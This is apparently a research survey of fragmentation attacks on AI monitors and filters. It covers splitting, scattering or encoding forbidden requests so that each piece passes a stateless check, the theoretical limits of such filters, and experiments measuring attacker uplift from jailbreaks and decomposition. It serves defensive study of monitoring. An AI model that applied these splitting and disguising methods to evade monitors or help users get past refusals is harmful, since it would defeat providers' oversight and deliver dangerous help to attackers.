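# Fragmentation attacks on AI monitors: harmful requests split into harmless-looking pieces, and the defences against them

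## What fragmentation attacks are and what a monitor can see

A fragmentation attack is a way to get forbidden help from an AI model by splitting or disguising the forbidden content so that no piece looks harmful until someone recombines the pieces. The usual target is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Providers train these models to refuse certain requests, and many add a monitor, a separate system that reads the model's traffic and can flag or block it. Fragmentation works against both the model and the monitor because each checks the pieces separately. The International AI Safety Report (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that harmful outputs had become harder to elicit, but that users could still sometimes get them by breaking requests into smaller steps.

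Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot that knows the secret recipe for its best cake and must never disclose it. A customer asks for the recipe, and the chatbot refuses. The customer then asks which ingredients the cake contains, mentioning an allergy. A few days later, the customer asks how much sugar and fat go into a cake, mentioning a diet, and then how long a cake of that size needs in the oven. Honest customers ask these questions every day, and the bakery wants its chatbot to answer them all, but together the answers come close to the recipe.

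The allergy question is harmless on its own, so a monitor that reads it finds nothing wrong. The harm comes from combining its answer with the answers to other requests. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that better classification of the current request cannot remove the ambiguity, since blocking it may harm an honest user and allowing it may give an attacker a necessary piece. They use the term "matched control" for a harmless request that asks for the same capability as an attacker's fragment. Here, the matched control is the same question from someone who really has the allergy, and any fair test of a monitor has to include such requests.

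### Three forms

The most common form is the decomposition attack, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into sub-requests that are each acceptable alone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines it as a list of sub-requests that together are enough to accomplish a harmful goal, though no single one is. The harmful tasks in its data have between three and thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven. Sun and colleagues also require that the service refuse the task when asked for it directly, and that the attacker's own model be unable to finish it without the service.

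Decomposition differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its training forbids. In decomposition, the model still refuses harmful requests, and every answer it gives is appropriate. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) concludes that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm this way without producing a malicious output.

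In the second form, the whole attack takes place in one context, the text the model works from at one time. The attacker scatters the forbidden content among harmless material and has the model reassemble it. The bakery's customer might spread the forbidden question through a long catering order and leave the chatbot to piece it together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this a reconstruction attack in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They work at the AI company Anthropic and found the weakness while testing an earlier generation of its filters.

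The third form disguises the content by encoding it, translating it or swapping in agreed substitute words. The chatbot might give the whole recipe as a fairy tale in which every ingredient has another name. This answer looks complete, but it is a fragment because its meaning is split between the tale in the output and the list of names in the input. A monitor that reads only one of them has half of the meaning. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that a reader can undo many disguises from the output alone.

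Scattering and disguising a request makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that combined these techniques on Claude Opus 4 and measured its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. They find the gap between the attacks more worrying than the losses are reassuring, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less. In a decomposition attack, the model answers plain questions, and the difficulty lies in planning the split and making sense of the results.

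### Who recombines the pieces

In a reconstruction attack, the target model recombines the pieces itself, where the monitor can see it. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable once the model starts to respond. In a decomposition attack, the recombining usually happens somewhere else. It may be done by a person who already knows how the parts fit, by a second, weaker model, or by an agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop and uses tools. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had the first case in mind when they gave the idea its early name, mosaic prompts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, study an orchestrating agent that alone holds the full objective, gives narrow jobs to other agents and combines what they return. Attackers have already used this arrangement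 against a deployed service.

These last cases all involve pooling, in which one party collects the answers to separate requests and combines them out of the provider's sight. The provider can log every question and answer and still have no record of the harmful step.

Most of the research assumes an attacker with two models, a strong one that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that doesn't refuse but can't do the whole task. Jones and colleagues observe that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones, so the attacker can send the hard parts to the strong model and the harmful parts to the weak one. They formalise this as a game in which the attacker, at each turn, looks at everything obtained so far, picks a model and a prompt, and receives an output. The attacker wins by producing an output that meets a fixed test for the harmful result, and loses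 after a set number of failed rounds.

The quantity of interest is uplift: how much more of a harmful task an attacker completes with the strong model's help than with the weak model alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, write it for a set of tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

where each *r* is the share of the tasks that the attacker completes accurately. If the weak model alone manages 10 tasks in 100 and the pair manages 45, the uplift is 35 percentage points. The subtraction matters. Without it, a test made of easy tasks would blame the strong model for things the attacker could have done at home.

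It is debatable how long the assumption will hold. The weak model in these studies is usually an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and it is weak only relative to the best models. *Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, estimates that open-weight models lag leading closed models by less than a year and that the gap is shrinking. As it shrinks, *r*_weak rises, uplift falls, and attackers can do more harmful tasks on their own machines, where no provider can monitor them. Brown and colleagues (2025) argue that some uplift would remain even at full parity, because a provider may run the same model a hundred times faster than an attacker can, attach tools and private data to it, or have a model that is better at some particular part of the work. These are plausible arguments, but they are not measurements.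 A provider's monitor can at best stop the harmful tasks that are too hard for the weak model and that can be divided into parts the strong model will do.

### From one message to several providers

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three choices: what part of the traffic it reads, when it gives a judgement, and how it turns that traffic into a suspicion score. The first choice matters most for fragmentation, since a monitor cannot connect two fragments unless it has access to both. A stateless monitor judges each message or exchange without memory of earlier ones, while a stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier requests and uses it to judge the current one. There are about six steps between the narrowest view and the widest, and the evidence below roughly follows that order.

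The narrowest monitor reads a single message, either a user's prompt or a model's answer. It is quick and takes little compute. Sun and colleagues point out that a check on the prompt alone can finish before the model produces its first word, so honest users notice no delay. But this kind of monitor is useless against an attacker who splits a harmful request into messages that each look harmless.

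An exchange classifier sees more, because it reads a model's output together with the input that produced it. This makes it well suited to catching disguised content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) explains that an answer in code words looks innocent alone, but much less so beside the prompt that set up the code. However, an exchange classifier that reads the allergy question with its answer still can't see the other exchanges.

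A monitor that reads a whole session can link all the questions the customer asks in it, but can't link them to questions from another session. That requires the user's history across sessions, and so a stable account or some other identifier. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, show why history matters with the example of a request to click a button on a website. The request may come from someone testing a page or from someone running a click farm to defraud advertisers, and a single click looks the same in both cases. Full histories are too long for a model to read at once, so their system at Anthropic writes a summary of a few hundred tokens (word fragments) for each interaction, then summarises the summaries, usually for a single user.

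An attacker can also spread requests across several accounts. All the requests that serve one harmful goal, whichever sessions or accounts they come from, form a campaign. When a campaign spans accounts, only a monitor that compares traffic across them has a chance of finding it. Sumers and colleagues mention a companion system, Clio, that groups conversations from many users to find patterns. Sun and colleagues describe two ways that grouping requests can go wrong. A monitor that splits one attack across several histories misses it, and one that merges harmless requests from unrelated users can make them look like an attack.

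The widest view would cover several providers, so that a monitor could see all the questions from an attacker who puts half to one company's model and half to another's. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page records that the member firms of this industry body signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that they have done so, including collections of jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company also shares intelligence from the misuse it disrupts with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The existing exchange of information can warn one company about an attack that another has already found, but it does not let them monitor both companies' traffic together as it arrives.

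### Recall, false positives and rare attacks

Tests of monitors often report recall, the false-positive rate and AUC. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Most monitors give each case a score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. AUC, short for "area under the curve", covers all thresholds at once. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

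None of the three depends on how common attacks are, though this matters a lot in practice. If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 80 of them, along with about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are therefore attacks. This share is the monitor's precision, and the table shows how it changes with the false-positive rate when recall stays at 80%.

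| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100,000 | 0.08% | upper limit in Pramod and colleagues' tests |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.8% | the example above |
| 0.5% | about 5,000 | 1.6% | Sun and colleagues' cap for unrelated traffic |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 14% | flag rate of Cunningham and colleagues' system on real traffic |
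| 0.008% | about 80 | 50% | the rate at which half of all flags are right |

The 80% recall is an assumption in every row, and the last measured rate counts all flags on live traffic, though nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless. Still, the gap between the first and fourth rows shows how much a common research setting differs from a working product.

The same problem arises in computer security, where Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than its ability to spot intrusions does. Recent work on AI finds the same. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector has a respectable AUC of 0.879, yet it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not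 Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, only 47.6% of its interventions are against real attacks. If attacks were ten times rarer, its rate of wrong interventions would have to be ten times lower to keep that share about the same.

Measured precision also depends on which harmless cases are used in the test. When 2% of runs are again attacks, the same detector of hijacked agents has a precision of 11.7% against ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% against deliberately difficult ones. A monitor for fragmentation attacks will look far better when tested against small talk than against matched controls.

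A provider can tolerate very few false positives if a flag blocks the user, but many more if it only sends the exchange to a second, more careful classifier. In one design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

Studies also count detections and errors differently. Brown and colleagues (2026) count a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, so a longer campaign gives the monitor more chances to catch it. They count false positives by conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, an honest user who holds 100 conversations has about a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Pramod and colleagues give separate credit for a flag that arrives before the harmful goal is complete, because a later flag comes too late to withhold the answers.

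## What can be proved about filters that judge one message at a time

Cryptographers have known since at least 1979 how to split a secret into pieces that are useless until someone puts them together. They call this secret sharing. In the smallest case, the secret is a single bit, *s*, and a fair coin toss determines a second bit, *r*. One person gets *r* and another gets *s* XOR *r*, which is 0 if *s* and *r* are the same and 1 if they differ.

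| Secret *s* | Coin toss *r* | *s* XOR *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The share *r* is the result of a coin toss that had nothing to do with the secret *s*. The other share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whether *s* is 0 or 1. Each share on its own therefore carries zero bits of information about *s*, but anyone who has both can XOR them together, which cancels *r* and leaves *s*.

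A monitor that reads one share at a time can only guess the secret, so its AUC stays at 0.5 regardless of training or computing power. It can easily recover the secret if it reads both shares together.

Fragments of real requests hide much less than strings of random bits do. A cake's list of ingredients, for example, already tells a rival baker part of the recipe. But real fragments are also harder to refuse. Few customers would mind if a provider refused to handle random bits, but a bakery has to say whether a cake contains nuts. Sun and colleagues prove that even a defender who knows exactly what every request would provide cannot tell which answers one party will combine if the accounts look unrelated.

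### Meaning, form and codes

In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues use the word "censorship" for any method a provider uses to regulate a model's inputs or outputs. Their filter passes on any string in a set *P* of permissible strings and replaces any other string with one from *P*, such as a refusal. Semantic censorship defines *P* by meaning, while syntactic censorship defines it by form. For example, a semantic rule might forbid the bakery's chatbot to reveal the recipe, and a syntactic rule might forbid it to output the word "cardamom". A computer can check a syntactic rule quickly and reliably, but a recipe with "cardamom" misspelt will pass. Many existing filters are semantic and rely on another language model to judge what a text means.

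Glukhov and colleagues argue that semantic censorship is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always get it right. Their argument concerns text that describes a computer program. A provider may want to block programs that behave like viruses. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that if some programs have a behavioural property like this and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. A filter is an algorithm, so it cannot correctly classify every program by such a property.

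The theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply in practice. It also rules out only a filter that never errs in either direction. A filter that refused every program it couldn't verify would let no virus through, but it would also refuse many harmless programs. The theorem covers only programs, so it gives no reason to expect mistakes about other text, such as a cake recipe. In *Position*, a revised version of the same paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) add that attackers may not be able to find the hard cases reliably, so it may be "overly conservative" to insist that a filter can verify everything.

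Their other argument is about codes, and it holds for text of limited length, so it comes closer to real systems. It assumes that a user can instruct the model to apply any reversible transformation to its answer, and that if a text is forbidden, so is any coded version the reader can decode. The second assumption seems right, since someone with the key can still read a recipe written in cipher.

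Suppose that a filter reads only outputs, and that it permits some texts and forbids others. Pairing a group of permitted texts with an equally large group of forbidden ones creates a code in which each permitted text stands for a forbidden one. When the chatbot replies "We open at nine", the filter cannot detect whether the customer holds a code in which this sentence stands for the recipe. If the customer does, the rule about coded versions makes the sentence forbidden, but the filter permits it. The same contradiction arises for every other permitted text, so the filter can avoid it only by permitting everything or forbidding everything.

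The proof treats any text that could carry a forbidden meaning as if it did, whereas a working filter judges by what the text is likely to mean. A code in which "We open at nine" stands for the whole recipe needs a code book containing the recipe, so a customer who has the book doesn't need to ask for the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues make the related point that attackers usually don't know which outputs the filter permits, so they have to use a code that works without this knowledge. Simple codes of that kind often produce text that looks encoded, and Cunningham and colleagues noted that a reader can undo many disguises from the output alone.

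The argument also does not cover exchange classifiers, because these see the instruction that set up the code. Glukhov and colleagues concede this for what they call global censorship, which uses both inputs and outputs. They doubt that global censorship solves the problem, since a filter may have to run a complicated instruction to find out what it will make the model do.

### Mosaic prompts

A mosaic prompt needs no code, and every piece of it obeys the rules, so it works against syntactic as well as semantic censorship. Glukhov and colleagues start from a principle in linguistics called compositionality. The meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they fit together. They write a forbidden text *w* as

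*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ),

where each *e* is a permissible piece and *S* is the structure that joins the pieces. The user asks for each piece in a separate context and never mentions *S*. The filter checks whether each piece belongs to *P*, and each one does. Isaac Asimov found the same loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. In his story, several robots each do something that seems innocent to them, and together they poison someone.

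How much an attacker gains this way depends on what the attacker already knows. No provider can forbid single letters, and any text can be built from them, but a user who knows which letters to ask for, and in what order, already has the text. The pieces must be small enough to pass the filter and large enough to teach the user something, and the user must know both *S* and which questions will produce the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues think the risk needs assessing case by case. The bakery is vulnerable because everyone knows the structure of a recipe. A rival lacks only the ingredients, quantities and oven time, which are what honest customers ask about.

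Glukhov and colleagues argue that even an output filter that allows only two different replies can leak any answer, one bit per context, if nothing restricts what the user may ask. In the 2024 version of their paper, the user also spreads the pieces over several accounts or public models, which they think makes the whole impossible to track. Their argument doesn't establish this, because it defines the filter as unable to see other contexts, whereas a provider that keeps records can see at least some of them.

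### How much an answer gives away

A filter that sorts answers into permitted and forbidden cannot record that a permitted answer brought someone closer to a forbidden one. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures what the attacker learns. It distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary, typically someone using a jailbreak, wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to become more confident of a forbidden answer, and doesn't care whether any single output looks harmful.

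They call the attacker's gain impermissible information leakage. For a question with one correct answer it is

leakage = *p*₁ log₂(*p*₁ / *p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before talking to the model and *p*₁ is the confidence afterwards. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Suppose a rival baker thinks that the secret spice is one of four, all equally likely, so *p*₀ is 0.25. After some harmless questions the rival is 90% sure of the right one. The leakage is 0.9 × log₂ 3.6, or about 1.66 bits, while complete certainty would be 2 bits. The factor *p*₁ at the front is there because a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% both multiply confidence by nine. With the factor, the larger rise counts a hundred times as much.

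A provider doesn't know in advance what the model will reply or what the attacker believes. The information censorship bound therefore averages over the possible replies and has to hold for every attacker the provider has in mind. For a given forbidden question, a filter meets the bound if

Σₕ *P*(*h*) Σₐ *p*(*a* | *h*) log₂ [*p*(*a* | *h*) / *p*(*a*)] ≤ ε

for every *p* in Φ and every choice of *k* requests. The symbols have these meanings:

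- *a* is a forbidden answer to the question, and the inner sum runs over all such answers.
- *h* is one possible record of the *k* requests and the replies that the filter let through. *P*(*h*) is the probability of that record, and the outer sum runs over all possible records.
- *p*(*a*) is the attacker's confidence in *a* at the start, and *p*(*a* | *h*) is the confidence after reading *h*.
- Φ is the set of starting beliefs that the provider wants to guard against, which might range from a novice's to an expert's.
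- *k* is the number of requests the attacker can make.
- ε is the most leakage the provider will accept.

The inner sum leaves out permissible answers, so a reply that makes the attacker confident of a harmless answer doesn't count against the limit, even if that answer is false.

Because nobody can check every combination of *k* requests, Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that keeps the leakage from each reply below ε without access to the other replies, like a stateless monitor. They prove that *k* such replies leak at most *k*ε plus a term for the dependence between replies. The secret bit shows why the extra term is needed. Each share alone leaks nothing, so *k*ε is zero, yet the two shares together leak one bit. That bit comes entirely from the dependence between the shares, because someone who knows *s* can work out either share from the other. For a cake, by contrast, the recipe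 fixes both the oven time and the sugar content, so once the recipe is known, neither adds anything about the other. The extra term is then zero, and the total leakage is at most the sum of the separate limits.

#### Randomised response

They give an example of such a filter, borrowed from surveys on embarrassing subjects. Researchers who run these surveys let chance influence what a respondent reports, so that no single answer gives the respondent away. The filter works as follows:

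1. The provider finds *L*, the largest average leakage that any single unfiltered reply could cause, over all possible requests and all attackers in Φ.
2. It sets *t* = ε / *L*, or *t* = 1 if ε is larger than *L*.
3. For each request, it releases the model's real reply with probability *t*. Otherwise it sends a safe reply, such as an empty one, that teaches the attacker nothing.

The average leakage is then at most *t* × *L* + (1 − *t*) × 0, which is no more than ε. The cost to honest users follows in the same way. If a real reply is worth *u* to a user and an empty one is worth nothing, the expected value of a request is

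*t* × *u* + (1 − *t*) × 0 = *tu*.

The filter reduces usefulness by the same factor as leakage. In the bakery's case *L* is 2 bits, since one reply could name the spice. Suppose the bakery will accept a total leakage of 1 bit and the replies are independent in the sense above. If an attacker can make only one request, *t* is 1/2, and the chatbot answers only half of its customers' questions. If the attacker can make ten, each reply may leak only 0.1 bits, so *t* falls to 5%. With a hundred requests, *t* is 0.5%, and the chatbot is nearly useless.

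The guarantee has two further weaknesses. It depends on *k*, but a filter that judges one message at a time cannot count an attacker's requests, so something else has to limit them. It also limits only the average leakage. With *t* at 5%, an attacker who asks the most revealing question ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one real reply, which reveals the whole secret. The average leakage is then about 0.8 bits, which is within the limit, but a provider guarding something truly dangerous would be unlikely to accept that risk.

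A cleverer filter could do better than tossing coins, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every filter that keeps the leakage from a single reply below ε. Suppose that an honest user wants to learn something too. Part of what a reply teaches this user may have nothing to do with the forbidden question, and the filter need not touch it. The rest bears on the forbidden question, and it splits again into what the reply reveals about forbidden answers, which the filter holds to ε, and what it reveals about permissible ones. So the user can learn at most

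ε + (what is unrelated to the forbidden question) + (what concerns permissible answers).

The filter need not withhold anything from a customer who wants the opening hours. But a customer who is allergic to the secret spice wants the same information as the rival, so the filter has to withhold it from both.

Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Researchers once tried to anonymise data by deleting names, but found that combinations of other details could still identify people. Differential privacy replaced this approach with a mathematical limit on how much a release of data can reveal about any one person. The new problem looks harder because honest users may need the sensitive fact itself. Statisticians rarely need to know about one particular person, so adding a little noise to the data does limited damage.

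Applying the bound also requires a list of forbidden answers. This is easy to write for the paper's experiments, because the questions are multiple-choice and the forbidden answer is the correct option. Nobody has a comparable list for "help with a cyberattack". The provider would also have to describe what attackers already believe and calculate *L* over every possible request. These requirements make the bound impractical for building a working filter, but it does show why a filter must lose usefulness when attackers and honest users want the same facts.

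### Filters weaker than the model they guard

More computing power can help a monitor that faces a disguised request, but not one that sees only one share of a secret. In practice, the filter usually has much less computing power than the model. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter with around 12 billion parameters, and notes that the models such filters protect can be far larger. A filter as large as the model would add a lot of delay and cost.

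An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), contains the main theorem. For any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts that runs about as fast as the innocent source. The adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful outputs, and no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones.

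The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that someone can make quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation, however many processors they use. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the idea in 1996 as a way to send messages that can't be read until later. Their version assumes that a certain long chain of multiplications has no shortcut for anyone who lacks a secret number. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers consider such assumptions standard, and newer versions may also withstand quantum computers. In the theorem, similarly, some properties of a text take a minimum amount of computation to detect, so a filter that has to answer sooner will miss them, while the model has time to find them.

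Ball and colleagues prove several variants, which differ in their assumptions and in which filters they defeat. In the table, "practical" means running in polynomial time, which includes any filter a provider could realistically run.

| What the filter reads | What the proof assumes | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those significantly faster than the model |
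| Prompts, where the model and the attacker share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All practical filters |
| Prompts, where the attacker uses the model's public key | Public-key encryption exists | All practical filters |
| Prompts and outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist, and neither the model nor the filter can measure harm directly | All practical filters, even ones slower than the model |

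The two variants with keys need a model that cooperates with the attacker, so they matter mainly if someone has tampered with the model. The variant for outputs covers cases where harm is hard to recognise, such as a long business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain clients. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so this result doesn't affect the bakery's filter if it has the recipe and can read the reply. They also extend the main theorem to filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them.

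The theorem proves that models with this weakness exist, but it doesn't show that any model now on sale is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that an auditor outside the company can't inspect the model, so the auditor's filter should work on any model, including a contrived one. They also argue that theoretical flaws often become practical. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than 60 million dollars from smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical edge case. Later work gives this second argument some support. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that researchers inspired by the theorem used a simpler method to get forbidden answers past the filters of several commercial chatbots.

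The theorem covers only filters that are "significantly faster" than the model. According to Ball and colleagues, this usually means that if the model takes *t* steps, the filter takes *t* to some power between 0 and 1. If that power were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters limited to about a thousand. A filter a tenth the size of its model might fall outside the proof. Ball and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability. The theorem supports a weaker claim, that a filter with far fewer resources than the model cannot come with a general guarantee. It doesn't show that an equally powerful filter would succeed, or that a somewhat weaker one must fail.

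Among fragmentation attacks, the theorem is relevant to disguised requests, where a filter with enough time could find the meaning hidden in the message. The theorem has little to do with decomposition, because the allergy question contains no hidden meaning.

The same distinction applies to monitors that read the model's internal state, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for such monitors because external filters can't access what happens inside the model. Reading the internal state may well help against disguises, since the model has to decode a disguised request to answer it, though Glukhov and colleagues doubt that this approach could come with guarantees. For decomposition, Sun and colleagues prove that the internal state can't reveal who pools the answers, because the model computes it from the same requests that the monitor can already read.

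### A security problem

Glukhov and colleagues conclude from their results that filtering is a computer security problem that machine learning alone will not solve. Someone who treats filtering as a machine learning problem responds to a missed attack by training a better classifier, while a security engineer expects some attacks to get through and tries to limit what those attacks can achieve by controlling access and monitoring users.

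They sketch two designs of this kind. In one, the provider gives every user, data source and tool a level of trust, and a tool carries out instructions only from sources at its own level or higher. A stranger's email then couldn't make the bakery's assistant issue a refund. In the other, the model may reply only with templates that the provider has approved in advance, with blanks for details such as names and dates. The provider can check every template, but the model becomes little more than a lookup table. Even with templates, a defence against mosaic prompts would require checking every combination of replies, which could take an unreasonable amount of work. So the security approach doesn't remove the problem of pooled answers either. Here it mainly contributes the advice to watch users as well as messages.

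There is still a good case for imperfect filters. The theorems above don't give a failure rate, so they are compatible with a filter that misses half of all attacks and with one that misses one in ten thousand. Virus scanners face the same undecidability result, and people run them anyway because they catch a lot of viruses. Filters are also inexpensive. As Quanta Magazine explains, a company can add one after release, when someone has found a new jailbreak, without retraining the model.

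Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested how much additional filtering helps. They put several types of filter around a range of models and increased the number of queries the filters could make to the model. The rate of harmful outputs fell as the number of queries grew, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter type. They see this as evidence that stronger filters of the same kind won't push the rate below that level. However, they identified harmful outputs by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs may be harmless replies that contain those words. Either way, the reduction benefits a provider that would otherwise have no filter.

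Sun and colleagues accept that, in principle, a filter that judges only the current request is also enough to stop an attacker who asks directly for the forbidden thing. The attacker then has to split the task, which takes more work than asking outright.

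## Experiments on how much split requests help an attacker

The extra work of splitting pays off only if it gives the attacker uplift over the weak model alone, and few existing collections of harmful tasks can measure this. Brown and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for a suitable test task:

- The weak model fails at it. On multiple-choice questions, this means doing no better than guessing.
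- The strong model refuses it when asked directly.
- A strong model that does not refuse can do it.

In the bakery's case, if the rival can guess the recipe, the chatbot's help adds nothing. If the chatbot would disclose it when asked directly, the rival doesn't need to split the question. If the chatbot has the recipe wrong, the attack fails however well the rival splits the question.

Popular tests fail at least one of these conditions. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, is too easy. On its chemical, biological and cybercrime requests, most of the models Brown and colleagues tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, is too rarely refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of its questions. The first two conditions are also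 hard to meet together, since models tend to refuse requests that are blunt about their purpose, and blunt requests are often easy. Brown and colleagues found no suitable tasks among difficult maths questions or standard jailbreak requests.

### Testing models one at a time

Developers usually test a new model for misuse on its own before releasing it. Jones and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is inadequate, because an attacker can combine two models to get what neither would provide alone. They tried four kinds of task: writing code with a deliberate security hole, writing hacking scripts, making explicit images, and writing tweets to turn particular people against a politician. They used three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3 as the strong models, and six open models as the weak ones. They also had models work through the split tasks alone, to check that any gain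 came from combining models.

The best-known result is for writing code with a security hole, where Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Llama alone succeeded in 2%, or 3% when it did every part of the split task itself, and Opus alone failed every time with either method. No other pair gained as much. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B, which started at about the same level, reached only 31%. Llama 2 13B went from 0% to 4%. The gain depended heavily on which weak model was used, and that model's score alone did not predict it well.

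The best pair of models wrote working hacking scripts in 22% of 130 cases, twice the rate of the best single model. On three sets of 100 image requests, the combined models succeeded on 14%, 30% and 54% of the requests, while no single model succeeded on more than 12% of any set.

These tests were inexpensive. Claude 3 Opus wrote the coding and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 judged the results. GPT-4 also played the users the tweets targeted, using posts from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation. Jones and colleagues labelled the images themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. Some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help.

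Brown and colleagues raise the more basic objection that later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the example tasks in the 2024 paper, so an attacker could ask them directly. Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus had refused at least 96% of the hacking tasks, which suggests that a task can meet the second condition for one generation of models and fail it for the next. This limits how far the percentages apply to later models. The argument about testing still holds, because a developer who tested Opus alone on the coding tasks would have seen a success rate of zero.

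### Fifty questions in biology

Brown and colleagues built new tasks to meet all three conditions, using a procedure they call Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to be more openly harmful, and a series of filters removed unsuitable ones.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 |
| Three strong models that are willing to answer all agree on the answer | 4,042 |
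| Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet refuses | 1,227 |
| Two weak models answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

An appendix to the paper gives a different count of 7,500 candidates over three rounds, but on either count only about 1% survived. The surviving questions seem to test knowledge of biology. Across ten models, the rank correlation between the score on these questions and general ability in biology was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions.

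The attacker in the main experiment had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and could query the strong model twelve times per question. Brown and colleagues tried four jailbreak methods and two versions of the decomposition attack. The table gives the share of questions the attacker answered correctly with the best jailbreak, and the range for the two decomposition attacks.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split requests |
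|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3–50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6–46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8–65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0–68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4–74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3–82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2–82.0% |

The most striking result, GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to between 45% and 51%, overstates the uplift because refusals count as wrong answers. A model that refuses everything scores zero, while anyone can score about 25% by guessing among four options. The weak model alone scored close to 25%, so GPT-5 added roughly 20 to 26 percentage points. An attacker who knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 50%.

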